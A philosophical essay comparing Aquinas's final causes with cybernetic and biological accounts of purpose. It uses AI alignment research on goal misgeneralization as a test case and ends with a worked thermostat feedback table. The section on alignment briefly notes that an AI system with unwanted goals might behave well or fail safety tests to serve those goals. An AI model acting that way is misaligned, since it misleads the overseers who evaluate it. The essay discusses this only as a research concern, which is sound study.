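# Feedback, teleonomy and final causes: mechanistic accounts of purpose compared with Aquinas

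## What is in dispute when a thing is said to have a purpose

Teleology is the study of ends, or purposes, and of explanations that appeal to them. Oliver (2013), in *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology*, finds no certain use of the word before 1728, when the German philosopher Christian Wolff applied it to the part of natural philosophy that deals with the ends of things, but the way of thinking is far older. To say that the heart beats to pump blood round the body is to give a teleological explanation. Histories of philosophy commonly treat the rejection of such explanations, in favour of ones that mention only what pushes or produces what, as a mark of the modern period. Yet biologists still use the language of purpose about birds, engineers about guided machines, and computer scientists about trained software. People in these fields disagree over whether such language states a fact about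 the thing itself and, if it does, whether that fact explains anything.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who took over Aristotle's theory of causes, held that "every agent, of necessity, acts for an end". He meant stones and plants as well as people, since each has a nature that inclines it one way rather than another, and the philosophers and theologians who follow him today, called Thomists, still defend the claim. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, used "teleological" in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* for purposeful behaviour that a system steers by how far it is from its goal. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Biologists wanted to speak of goals in living things without supposing any special life-force, and the evolutionary biologist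 Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, traced such goals to a program that the organism carries. The newest party to the dispute is AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces their concern back to Wiener, who in 1960 urged people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

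### The four causes of a house

In *Four Causes*, a passage from his *Physics*, Aristotle starts from the premise that nobody knows a thing without being able to explain why it is so. He distinguishes four kinds of explanation, which a house can illustrate. Its material cause is what it consists of, such as bricks, planks and stone. Its formal cause, or form, is what makes these materials a house rather than a heap and gives the house its characteristic powers, such as keeping out rain. Its efficient cause is the builder, who turned a bare plot into a house. An efficient cause brings about a change by acting, and it is the closest of the four to what "cause" means in modern English. The final cause, or end, of the house is shelter. A final cause is that for the sake of which something acts or happens.

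Calling bricks a cause of a house sounds odd today, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests that the oddity goes away if we think of a cause as a type of explanation. These explanations are still about the world. Someone who says that houses have a final cause is claiming that an account of the bricks and the builder's movements is incomplete until it mentions shelter. The end also gives the steps their order. Builders dig trenches, cut beams and lay bricks, and each step makes sense only as a step toward the finished house.

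For Aristotle, explaining a thing by its purpose does not depend on what its builder wants. He names the art of casting bronze as the efficient cause of a bronze statue, and the artisan only secondarily, because the art determines what steps a statue requires, whoever carries them out. That let him explain things with no mind in the same way. He imagines an opponent who argues that rain falls because vapour cools, and that if the corn then grows, this is a coincidence. The opponent extends this to an animal's teeth, which he says grow sharp in front and broad behind from material causes alone, and the animals that happen to get a useful set survive. Aristotle replies that the useful arrangement turns up regularly, and that coincidence cannot explain a regular connection between what grows and what the animal needs. His argument presents final causes as the best explanation of this regularity,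 but does not prove that nature contains them. Its strength therefore depends on the rival explanations available, and Darwin later provided a much stronger rival.

### Ends, functions and makers

Most processes eventually stop, but the point at which they stop need not be their end, or purpose. A rainstorm, for example, does not occur in order to finish. Aristotle holds that, of the things that come last, only what is best counts as an end, though he accepts an apparent good as well as a real one. For Mayr, a goal is laid down for a process from the start, as the adult is for the fertilised egg, whereas we discover a mere endpoint only after the fact. He complained that philosophers had used the Greek word *telos* for both, even calling day the *telos* of night.

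The two tests can give different results. A homing missile has its target from the moment of launch, whether or not hitting it does any good. Rain may save a harvest even though nothing in the cloud was directed toward that end. Aristotle's allowance for apparent goods helps with people, who often aim at the wrong thing, but much less with stones and machines, because nothing appears good or bad to them.

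Goals also differ from functions. A function is what a part or tool is for, while a goal is something a whole system pursues. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, and finding food is a goal of the whole animal. A thing can have a function without having a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a clock, which someone designed for a purpose but whose movement does not tend toward any final condition. Not every useful effect is a function, either. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what they are for, and a theory of function should explain why. It should also allow a part to have a function it fails to perform, as when a heart pumps badly. Both demands are standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), although some philosophers reject the second.

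Biologists complicate the dispute by using "function" in two senses. A rabbit's legs have the function of locomotion, which a physiologist can describe without teleology. Mayr distinguishes this from their biological role, which may be to help the rabbit escape a predator. Only the role explains what the legs are for. Philosophers also disagree about how functions relate to goals. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, holds that a part has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, which would make goals the more basic notion. Others derive functions from the history of natural selection, without appealing to goals.

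The shelter a house provides matters to the people inside and not to the bricks. An intrinsic end is one that a thing has by its own nature. An imposed end, which many writers call extrinsic, is one that a thing has only because a maker or user directs it to that end. Nahas contrasts a knife, whose purpose comes from its maker or user, with an organism, whose own activity serves its growth and survival. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, contrasts an oak with a bed: growing and reproducing belong to what an oak is, while nothing in the wood of a bed makes it a thing for sleeping on. Beds, knives and houses are artefacts, things whose organisation comes from a maker's skill.

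### Describing a purpose and explaining by one

An observer who reports that a bird holds a southerly course for weeks and corrects for crosswinds is describing directed behaviour, which anyone with a tracking device could check. If the observer adds that the bird flies south *because* doing so gets it out of the winter, the purpose becomes part of the explanation of why the bird flies at all.

Some writers on biology accept goal-directedness only as a description of behaviour, which science must then explain without appealing to goals. Most of those who want a naturalistic theory of function also expect talk of functions to explain why an organ is there or what it contributes. Rosenblueth and colleagues recommended studying purpose provided that the study avoided problems of causality, whereas Aquinas counted the end among the causes. Two people can therefore agree that a machine is goal-directed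 and still disagree about whether its goal explains anything it does. Some apparent disputes between the cyberneticians and the Thomists are of this kind.

### The worry about backward causation

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, teleology was discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. A cause comes before its effect or at the same time. When a man takes up walking in March for the sake of his health in June, his June health does not yet exist, so it cannot make him walk. If it is a cause of the walking nonetheless, then a later event has brought about an earlier one. Hardly anybody would accept such backward causation to explain why he walks.

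Aristotle seems almost to invite the charge that final causes act from the future. He writes that two things can cause each other, though in different ways. Hard work causes fitness as a source of change, and fitness causes hard work as its end. A critic will ask how an end can be a cause without acting from the future. The question is harder to answer when the end is never reached. If a man walks for his health through March and April and dies in May, he has walked exactly as he would have had he lived, but there is no later state of health that could have caused his walking.

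Mayr considered the objection that future goals cannot direct current events. In an earlier book he listed it with three other long-standing objections to teleology in biology: that it introduces a special life-force, that it conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and that it attributes minds to things that lack them. One can avoid a cause in the future by saying that the thing now desires the goal, but this raises the objection about minds.

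### Four test cases

A dropped stone falls until it hits the ground. For Mayr the ground is only an endpoint, while Oliver, explaining Aristotle, writes that a rock "intends its appropriate low place". The dispute is over whether reliably producing a result, without awareness or steering, is enough for a process to have an end.

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature set on its dial, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that the difference between a system's present state and a goal state controls the system's output. Does correcting an error in this way amount to having a goal, or does the goal belong only to the person who set the dial?

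The wood thrush is a songbird that breeds in the forests of eastern North America and leaves for Central America in the autumn. Mayr says that it "migrates to warmer climates in order to escape the winter". This is one of his examples of the kind of sentence that philosophers wanted to remove from biology and he wanted to keep. But a young thrush on its first journey has never seen a winter. If the sentence is true, it is not obvious whether what makes it true is in the bird, in the history of its species or in the nature of a thrush.

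In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and went competently to the far right. Did the network have a goal of its own, different from the one its trainers intended, or does "goal" here only summarize a pattern in its movements?

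### Why alignment researchers need the notion

The misplaced coin shows why people who work on AI safety cannot easily do without the word. In a new level, an agent that runs into the first obstacle gets a low score, and so does an agent that clears every obstacle but goes to the wrong place. To say that the first has lost its skill, while the second has kept its skill but pursues something else, one needs some notion of what an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Because it can occur, rewarding a system for the right thing does not guarantee that the system will pursue it. They argue that this failure might be the more dangerous of the two, because an incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a capable system with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

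The other reason is that knowing an agent's goals helps to explain and predict what it does, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They add that no established method exists for attributing goals reliably. Behaviour alone can mislead. A system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well, or fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, agree that a key aim of alignment research is to monitor for goals that might otherwise go undetected. But they doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

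*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, gives a common definition of alignment under which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its creators or operators intend. It acknowledges that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice alignment research currently deals only with behaviour. This is reasonable as long as new conditions resemble those in which people observed the system. In the coin game, the new conditions differed from training, where getting the coin and running to the right had produced the same behaviour. An observer who watched only the training runs could not tell which of the two the agent had learned.

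## How an end can be a cause in Aquinas

Anyone who asks whether the agent in the coin game was pursuing the coin or the far right of the level assumes that it was pursuing something. Aquinas claimed, much more generally, that every agent acts for an end. By an "agent" he meant anything that brings about a change, so a fire heating a pot is as much an agent as the cook who lit it. His claim therefore covers all efficient causes.

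### The argument from a definite effect

The best-known version of the argument is in *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas begins with matter, which cannot give itself a new form. Bronze, for example, can become a statue only if an agent shapes it. Aquinas says that an agent that was not fixed on some effect would not do one thing rather than another. To produce a definite effect, it must be fixed on something definite, which has the character of an end. In a person, the will fixes the agent on its end, while in other things this is done by a natural inclination, a tendency toward a determinate kind of result that the thing has because of its form. The end is therefore the first of the causes, because without it the agent would not act and the matter would never receive its form.

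In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, Aquinas argues that an agent no more inclined toward one result than any other would bring about none of them until something inclined it toward one. Since agents do act, each must tend toward some determinate effect, and "this is called his end". At this stage, an end is only the effect toward which an agent tends. Aquinas has not yet said that the agent knows about it or gains anything from it.

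Aquinas reasons in two steps. From the fact that fire heats and never cools, he first infers that something about the fire determines what it does, which few people would dispute. He then takes whatever determines it to be a tendency *toward* heating, which makes heating the fire's end and not merely its usual result. This second step is less secure, and most of the later disagreement is about it.

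Aquinas gives other arguments for this conclusion in the same chapter. One is that every action must have a stopping point, as a physician stops working once the patient is healthy. If every action were for the sake of something further, without limit, no agent could begin, because nothing moves toward what it cannot reach. Aquinas also argues from likeness. An intelligent agent has the result in mind before it acts, and he thinks that a likeness of the result exists beforehand in a natural agent too. Fire produces fire, and an olive tree produces an olive tree. This argument has the advantage of suggesting where the end might be in an agent that has no mind. It works best for reproduction, and less well for cases such as fire hardening clay, where the fire itself is not hard.

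Aquinas holds that an action can have an end even when the person doing it has not set one. His example is a man who rubs his beard without thinking about it. The rubbing seems to have no end, but Aquinas says the man does it because a disorder of the bodily fluids has made him itch.

### Intending an end without deliberating

In *The four causes*, a chapter of his short treatise *De principiis naturae* (*On the Principles of Nature*), Aquinas writes that every agent intends an end, but it does not follow that every agent knows the end or deliberates about it. An agent needs to know its end only if it could act in opposite ways, as a person can. Nature already determines what a natural agent will do, so it has nothing to choose. This addresses one of the standard objections Mayr listed, that saying fire intends to heat seems to attribute a mind to it.

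Aquinas illustrates this with an example from Avicenna, the eleventh-century Persian philosopher. A harpist does not deliberate over every pluck of the strings. If he did, there would be gaps between the notes and the music would suffer. If a person, who can deliberate, can act for an end without deliberating, then a natural agent can do so even more easily. For such an agent, intending is "nothing else than to have a natural inclination to something".

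Aquinas's harpist does not think about each note, but he has learned the piece and knows that he is playing it. Pasnau (2020) reports in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages* that Aquinas himself, commenting on Aristotle, explained that artists need not deliberate because they have already done so. The example therefore shows that one can intend an end without deliberating at the time, but not that one can intend an end without a mind. When Aquinas says that fire and stones intend ends, he is relying on his definition, under which a mindless thing intends whatever its form inclines it to. Even if we drop the word "intend", the question remains whether things have such inclinations and whether these are really directed at anything.

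### Walking for the sake of health

Aristotle had said that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work. In the next chapter of the treatise, Aquinas says much the same of walking and health. He explains that this is not circular, because the end depends on the agent for its existence, while the agent depends on the end for its action. A doctor brings health into existence but does not make it the end of the treatment. Health accounts for the doctor's acting as one on this occasion, but does not make anyone a doctor. Aquinas calls the end the "cause of causes" because the agent acts, and matter takes on a form, only for its sake.

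The efficient cause also comes before the end in time, while the end comes first in completeness. Similarly, a boy comes before the man in time, but the man comes first in completeness because growing up is a movement from the incomplete to the complete. A doctor's work comes before the patient's health in time, but is complete only when it results in health.

Aquinas then distinguishes two kinds of necessity, which helps to show how an end can explain something without setting it in motion. An animal must die because of what its body consists of, and he calls this absolute necessity. The other kind is conditional. No woman has to conceive, but conception is necessary if a human being is to come into existence. An end explains in this conditional way, because certain steps must come first if the end is to be reached, and we understand those steps by seeing what they are needed for.

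In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas considers the objection that final causes require backward causation. He replies that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that it is a cause insofar as the agent intends it. A man who walks for his health already intends to become healthier when he sets out. Even if he dies before he gets any fitter, health as he intended it still explains why he went for the walk.

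According to Pasnau, later medieval writers usually cited Avicenna for this answer. Avicenna held that the end is a cause as something in the mind and an effect as an existing object. Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, disagreed. When a man wants a bath, the bath in his mind moves him to walk there, but Averroes counted the bath in the mind as an efficient cause. He argued that the final cause must be the real bath in the town, since that is what the man seeks. Pasnau thinks the dispute is mainly about labels, since everyone agreed that the man wants a real bath and gets to it by thinking of it.

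If an end acts only by being in somebody's mind, a critic can say that the desire is an ordinary efficient cause and that no other cause is involved. A Thomist can reply that nobody can say *which* desire it is without mentioning the bath. This is a good reply for someone who uses "cause" in Aristotle's broad sense, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a cause has to produce something. On Pasnau's account, that narrower sense was already becoming more common in the Middle Ages, which is partly why final causes came to look doubtful.

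A grain of wheat can sprout without any farmer having that grain in mind. Its inclination takes the place of an intention. *Final Causality*, an article in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, explains that the mature plant exists beforehand only as a tendency in the grain. The grain has this tendency from the start, even if a bird eats it the next day, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. The objection about backward causation therefore fails for wheat as it does for the walker. But the whole case for an end in the wheat now depends on whether the tendency is directed at the mature plant or simply leads to it.

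### Why an end is also a good

Aquinas then argues that every agent acts for a good. An agent tends toward a definite thing only because that thing suits it in some way, and what suits a thing is good for it. He adopts the old definition of the good as what all things desire, so the end at which a tendency comes to rest is by definition a good. He counts existence itself as a good, and observes that natural things resist destruction as far as they can.

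Aquinas makes a modest claim when he calls an end good or best. Weigel (2024) explains in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* that to call a thing's condition good is to consider what it is, or could become, as the object of a tendency, so goodness is not an extra property. "Best" also does not mean perfect. Humans are not the fastest animals and do not have the best sense of smell, but they are well enough equipped to survive and have children. What is good for one thing can also destroy another, and Aquinas remarks that there would be no lions if no animals were killed. So he can call the end a fire tends toward good without welcoming the burning of a house. Stones are also less of a problem for him than for Aristotle, since on this view an end does not have to appear good to the agent.

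In one place Aquinas makes the stronger claim that what happens in nature is always or mostly for the better, as when leaves are placed so that they protect the fruit. He adds that what happens most of the time cannot be due to chance. Darwin explained this kind of fact in another way. The more modest sense of "good" does not depend on the stronger claim.

A thing with an end can fail to reach it. We blame a physician, but not a builder, for failing to heal the sick, because healing was never the builder's end. Aquinas points out that people also find fault with nature, as when a birth is malformed, and he concludes that nature too acts for ends. He traces such failures to a defect in what the agent acts with. A man limps because his leg bone is bent, and his power of walking does not aim at the limp. The agent does not intend the bad result, just as someone who eats poison believing it is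 honey does not intend to eat poison.

Koons's *Design and Teleology* gives a reason to doubt the sceptic's reply that "malformed" only means unusual. Injury or illness can leave a part of the body that rarely or never does what it should, yet it may still be, say, the part that processes the shapes of things seen. What it is *supposed* to do cannot then be what it usually does. Koons proposes that a thing is supposed to produce a result in certain circumstances if its nature includes a power to do so. If something has one power to produce a result and another power not to, in the same circumstances, he says that perhaps it is bound to fail at one of the two, or perhaps the circumstances are not really the same. The first answer is hard to accept, because an unstable atom may or may not decay in the next hour, and it would be odd to say that it has failed at something either way.

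### Whether a disposition is enough

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham accepted that fire has a nature but denied that this gives us any reason to think it has an end. Pasnau reports that, for Ockham, we fully explain why fire heats wood, and does not cool it, by mentioning the nature of fire. Someone who followed reason alone would say that there is no point in asking what the fire is doing it *for*, since that question applies to voluntary actions. As a Christian, Ockham believed that God has a plan for everything, but he did not think that philosophy could prove it, and he accepted Aristotle's arguments for ends only in the case of free agents. Aquinas took the uniform behaviour of fire to show that it is fixed on an end, whereas Ockham took the same uniformity as a reason not to ask what end it has.

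Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote around 1600, states a similar difficulty in *De causa finali in communi*. The difficulty is that the regular behaviour of natural things shows that their inclinations have definite terms, or stopping points, and this is enough for them to produce their effects in their own right and not by chance, even if no further kind of causality is involved. In his example, God the Father begets the Son, a perfectly definite result that theologians attribute to the Father's nature and not to an end that causes it. Aquinas could hardly have dismissed this example. A defender of Aquinas might reply that the argument in the *Summa Theologiae* concerns agents that bring matter into a new condition, and that nothing like this happens in God. But the defender would then be conceding that a definite effect is not enough by itself to prove an end.

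Aquinas's own physics contains another example of a regular, definite result that is not an end. He believed that whenever fire comes to be from air, the air stops being air. Yet he denies that the loss of the air is an end, because the change is ordered to the fire and the loss merely accompanies it. His reason is that a loss is only an absence, and nothing tends toward an absence. That may be right, but it is a premise about being and goodness, and the argument from a definite effect does not supply it. Owens (2020), in *Aquinas’ Fifth Way*, gives the more familiar example of volcanic eruptions, which regularly throw up beautifully patterned clouds of dust, though nobody says that the volcano is aiming at the pattern.

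Several contemporary Thomists answer the sceptic by claiming that every disposition is directed toward an effect. Feser (2009) argues that unless a cause in some way points to its effect, we can't make sense of why it reliably produces that effect rather than another, or none. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, could find nothing in a cause that would tell us what effect to expect. Feser thinks such puzzles about causation arose because philosophers had stopped believing that causes point to their effects. Koons holds that having a power to produce a result in given circumstances is the same as having the natural function of producing it in those circumstances. For example, an electron's power to repel other electrons is directed toward their moving apart. He cites Rota for the view that nature contains ends wherever a thing acts by its own powers, and George Molnar for the idea that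 a power is, in a sense, "about" its effects. Elsewhere Koons writes that anything that has powers by nature acts for the sake of exercising them.

This argument has some merit. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never gets wet. We cannot say what solubility is without mentioning dissolving, so the sugar has a property that concerns an event that may never happen, and no record of what the sugar has done would reveal that property. Ockham believed in natures, so he had already accepted more than bare regularity. Humeans, however, accept only regularities and are content to leave unmet Feser's demand that something make them intelligible.

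But even against Ockham, the Thomists establish rather little. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser gives the example of a match. The phosphorus in its head is directed toward producing flame and heat, though it has no awareness and, unlike an eye or a kidney, does not serve the good of any larger whole. He takes this to be the lowest of at least five levels of teleology in nature. The higher levels are processes with several stages, such as the water cycle, and then the lives of plants, of animals and of people. For the lowest level he borrows the phrase "stripped-down core notion" from the historian of philosophy Paul Hoffman. In *The return of final causality*, Feser (2013) counts Hoffman among the thinkers outside Thomism who have defended something like Aristotle's view.

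In this sense, the end of a power is whatever it is a power to do. Ockham could accept this and object that it only restates the claim that fire heats by nature. If "end" means only this, Aquinas's argument succeeds for anyone who believes in powers. But it does not show that the result is good for the thing that has the power, for which Aquinas needs his further premises, and it gives no reason to think that the thing will adjust what it does to reach that result.

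Koons also argues that a materialist who believes in powers but rejects biological ends has to say that all real powers are physical or chemical, and that living things are a by-product. The materialist would then have to accept that an electron has an end, in the stripped-down sense, but deny that a migrating bird has any end as a bird, which is nearly the reverse of what most people would expect.

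### From ends to a directing mind

Aquinas also uses ends to argue for the existence of God in the Fifth Way, the last of five such arguments near the beginning of the *Summa Theologiae*. Weigel lays out its steps. Some natural bodies that lack intelligence always or usually act in the same way, so as to obtain what is best, and this shows that they reach their end by a tendency and not by chance. But a thing without intelligence tends to an end only if something with intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. So an intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

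The claim that there are ends in nature is only the first premise. The second, which Aquinas states there without defending, introduces the mind. In *Man's Ultimate End* he argues that things that lack reason have no concept of an end, so they cannot order anything toward one, and something else must do it for them. Owens gives a different argument. Like Mayr, he holds that a goal, unlike a mere outcome, is in place from the start. When a plant puts down roots, no mind on earth has picked out in advance which result would count as success, so Owens concludes that if the plant has a goal, some other mind must hold it.

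This defence makes the first premise harder to accept. If a goal has to be in a mind beforehand, nobody can agree that plants have goals without already agreeing that there is a mind behind them, and an atheist should deny that plants have goals. But if the plant's own inclination is enough to give it a goal, as *De principiis naturae* suggests, then the second premise needs some other support.

Feser and Koons both take the second course. According to Feser, the immediate source of a vine's tendencies is its form, and we can discover those tendencies by studying the vine, just as we can learn that copper conducts electricity without asking what God had in mind. He agrees with Aquinas that the tendencies come ultimately from God, but says that showing this takes further argument. Koons sees no contradiction in a purpose without a designer, but he treats a designer as the best explanation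 of why perhaps 10 to the 80th power fundamental particles fall into a few dozen kinds, each with mathematically precise dispositions. In *The Fifth Way*, he adds that the ends of different things are compatible enough for most things to reach their ends most of the time. Fire, for example, can destroy other bodies, and if nothing limited this power, those bodies could not exercise their own. On this reading, Aquinas's earlier arguments have already established a first cause, and he only has to show that it is intelligent.

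Pasnau doubts that Aquinas would have separated the two claims so sharply. On his reading, Aquinas thinks a mindless thing can have an end only because a rational being has ordered it to one. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* presents the two sides as compatible, because things act through principles of their own and God gives them those principles. Whether the end is then really the thing's own is a separate dispute. Whatever Aquinas believed about where ends come from, a reader can accept his argument that agents have ends and still reject the Fifth Way. Even accepting both premises does not establish the Fifth Way's conclusion. As Weigel points out, everything in nature could have something directing it without one being directing it all.

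### The stone and the thrush

Aquinas thought that a dropped stone falls for an end. Earthy bodies tend downward because of their form, toward the place where they are best preserved, so nothing needs to keep pushing the stone as it falls. Oliver explains that, for Aristotle, what moves a falling body is whatever first gave it its form, much as a father is in a sense always the mover of his son. If someone throws the stone upward, against its inclination, Aristotle calls its motion violent.

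Modern physics does not hold that stones belong in a low place. A Thomist can say instead that bodies with mass have a power to attract one another. But then the stone's power is directed toward the approach of the two bodies, no longer toward a low place, and the ground merely stops the stone. The Thomist can therefore agree with Mayr that the ground is a mere endpoint, while still holding that the fall has an end in the stripped-down sense. Little remains of the idea that falling is good for the stone, which may well shatter when it lands.

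Aquinas says that animals tend toward ends they apprehend, although they have no concept of an end as such. According to *Final Causality*, the goal exists beforehand in an animal as an image of something it desires. This account fits a thrush that has spotted a berry, but a young thrush on its first journey south can hardly have an image of escaping the winter. Elsewhere Aquinas allows a single human act to have one proximate end and several remote ones, and the same distinction may help here. The bird might apprehend only something close at hand, while its nature inclines it, without its knowing, to escape the winter.

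The remote end is good for the thrush, which would probably starve if it stayed behind, but nobody could say the same of the stone. The thrush can also fail to reach its end, as when a bird with a faulty sense of direction flies out over the Atlantic and drowns. On this account, the thrush flies south in order to escape the winter, and this is true because of the kind of thing a thrush is. Aquinas puts the inclination in the bird's form, but he does not say how a form keeps a bird on course in a crosswind.

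## Purpose as negative feedback: the 1943 definition

To stay on course in a crosswind, a bird has to register how far the wind has pushed it and turn back by about the right amount. Engineers had long built machines that do something similar, such as the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that correction of this kind is what makes behaviour teleological, in animals and machines alike.

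The idea came out of war work. Aircraft had become so fast that gunners had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived, and Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict that position. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success. Because a human pilot flew the plane and a human gunner usually pointed the gun, the two men also had to think about how people control their movements. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalls their conclusion that feedback is extremely important in voluntary action. Few people who pick up a pencil know which muscles to contract. They decide to pick it up, and the hand then moves to reduce the remaining distance. This requires the nervous system to receive continual reports of that distance.

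### Behaviour seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a method of study before they discuss purpose. Studying an object behaviouristically means examining its output, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and how this output depends on its input, the outside events that modify the object. The method ignores whatever is inside the object. They contrast it with the functional method, which investigates an object's structure and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental. ("Functional" here does not refer to what a part is for.) An engineer who takes a thermostat apart is using the functional method, while a tenant who notices that the radiators come on whenever someone opens a window is using the behaviouristic one.

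Nahas quotes a 1945 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener say that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. This is why the behaviouristic method suited people who wanted to compare animals with machines.

By behaviour they mean any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings that someone could detect from outside. This covers almost everything that happens, so they narrow it down in stages, starting with the source of the energy. In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy, perhaps from a store it built up earlier. In passive behaviour the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a ball. They count a bird's soaring as passive too, because the bird uses energy that remains in the air.

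Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme. A falling stone is excluded at the first stage because it does not supply the energy for its fall. The same rule excludes a hawk that glides toward its roost on a rising current, although it seems to have as much of a purpose as a hawk that flaps its wings. Nahas notes that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that some passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass, can have a purpose. The gliding hawk can then count as purposeful, but they lose their simplest reason for excluding the stone.

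### Purposeful and random behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Behaviour that is not interpreted this way is purposeless, or random. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo, this might be contact with a ship. The definition does not require that reaching the goal be good for the object, whereas Aquinas thought that every end is also a good.

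Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, and even call the definition "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, and the movements follow automatically. The purpose of such an act, they say, is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They suggest that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the stimulation set off movements without setting off a purpose.

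This defence fits awkwardly with the decision to ignore the inside of the object, because we know about our own purposes from the inside, and the nervous system is the sort of thing that the functional method studies. It also supports the claim that people have purposes much more than the claim that torpedoes do. The philosopher Richard Taylor soon attacked the definition with counterexamples, and Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to him in 1950.

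"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not treat all machines as purposeful. A roulette wheel is not, since its makers design it to favour no result. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not toward a final condition. People use guns to hit targets, but they can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not "intrinsic to the performance of the gun". A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers itself to the target, and the paper calls such machines intrinsically purposeful.

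"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than the one in which an oak has an intrinsic end. The torpedo steers itself, but it seeks ships only because somebody built it to do so, so its end is imposed. Nahas objects that if purpose is simply a kind of behaviour, it is unclear what an extrinsic purpose would be.

### With and without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" in a special sense, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Engineers speak of feedback whenever some of a machine's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the original one and corrects nothing. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, restrains the object from going past its goal.

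A snake striking at a frog has a goal but, they say, no feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends. This is an argument from the functional method, because it depends on how nerves work. A strict behaviourist could reach the same conclusion by moving the frog in mid-strike and seeing whether the snake misses. Their other example is a machine, insensitive to light, that someone has set to run into a lamp.

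Just before giving these examples, they write: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." If that were literally true, the snake's strike would have no purpose, because it happens without feedback. They explain that some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behaviour. Nahas concludes that they use "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the goal has to set off any purposeful behaviour, but such signals go on adjusting the behaviour only if it is teleological.

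This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for the machine, which never receives a signal from the lamp. The person who aimed the machine did see the lamp, but relying on that means counting the person as part of the system. A single look before acting is also not negative feedback as the paper defines it, because nothing compares the result with the goal. It therefore seems better to keep the classification and give up the sentence.

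MIT's course notes *Introduction to Feedback System Design* (2016) illustrate what feedback adds with a robot that starts eleven metres from a wall and has to stop one metre away from it. A timer can switch the robot off after the calculated journey time, or a light sensor can switch it off when the reading from a lamp on the wall corresponds to one metre. Both methods work as long as nothing changes. But if someone fits larger wheels, the robot with the timer will probably go too far and may crash into the wall, while the robot with the sensor still stops in the right place.

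An observer who never saw anyone change the wheels could not tell from the robots' movements which of them was using feedback. Similarly, the training runs in the coin game did not show what the agent had learned.

Feedback also has a weakness, because a feedback system corrects only the error it measures, which may not be the error its designer cares about. If someone puts a brighter lamp on the wall, the robot with the sensor stops too early. It reliably reaches a certain level of brightness, which the designer chose because, with the old lamp, that was the brightness one metre from the wall.

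### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a room is at 10 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20. Real thermostats usually just switch the heating on and off, but this one can heat or cool the room by any amount. At each step it measures the error, which is 20 minus the present temperature, and changes the temperature by *k* times the error. An error of *e* becomes *e* − *ke*, so each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). The error starts at 10 degrees, so after *n* steps it is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

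| *k* | Each step multiplies the error by | Temperature after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 25 | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 35 | −2.5 | 53.75 |

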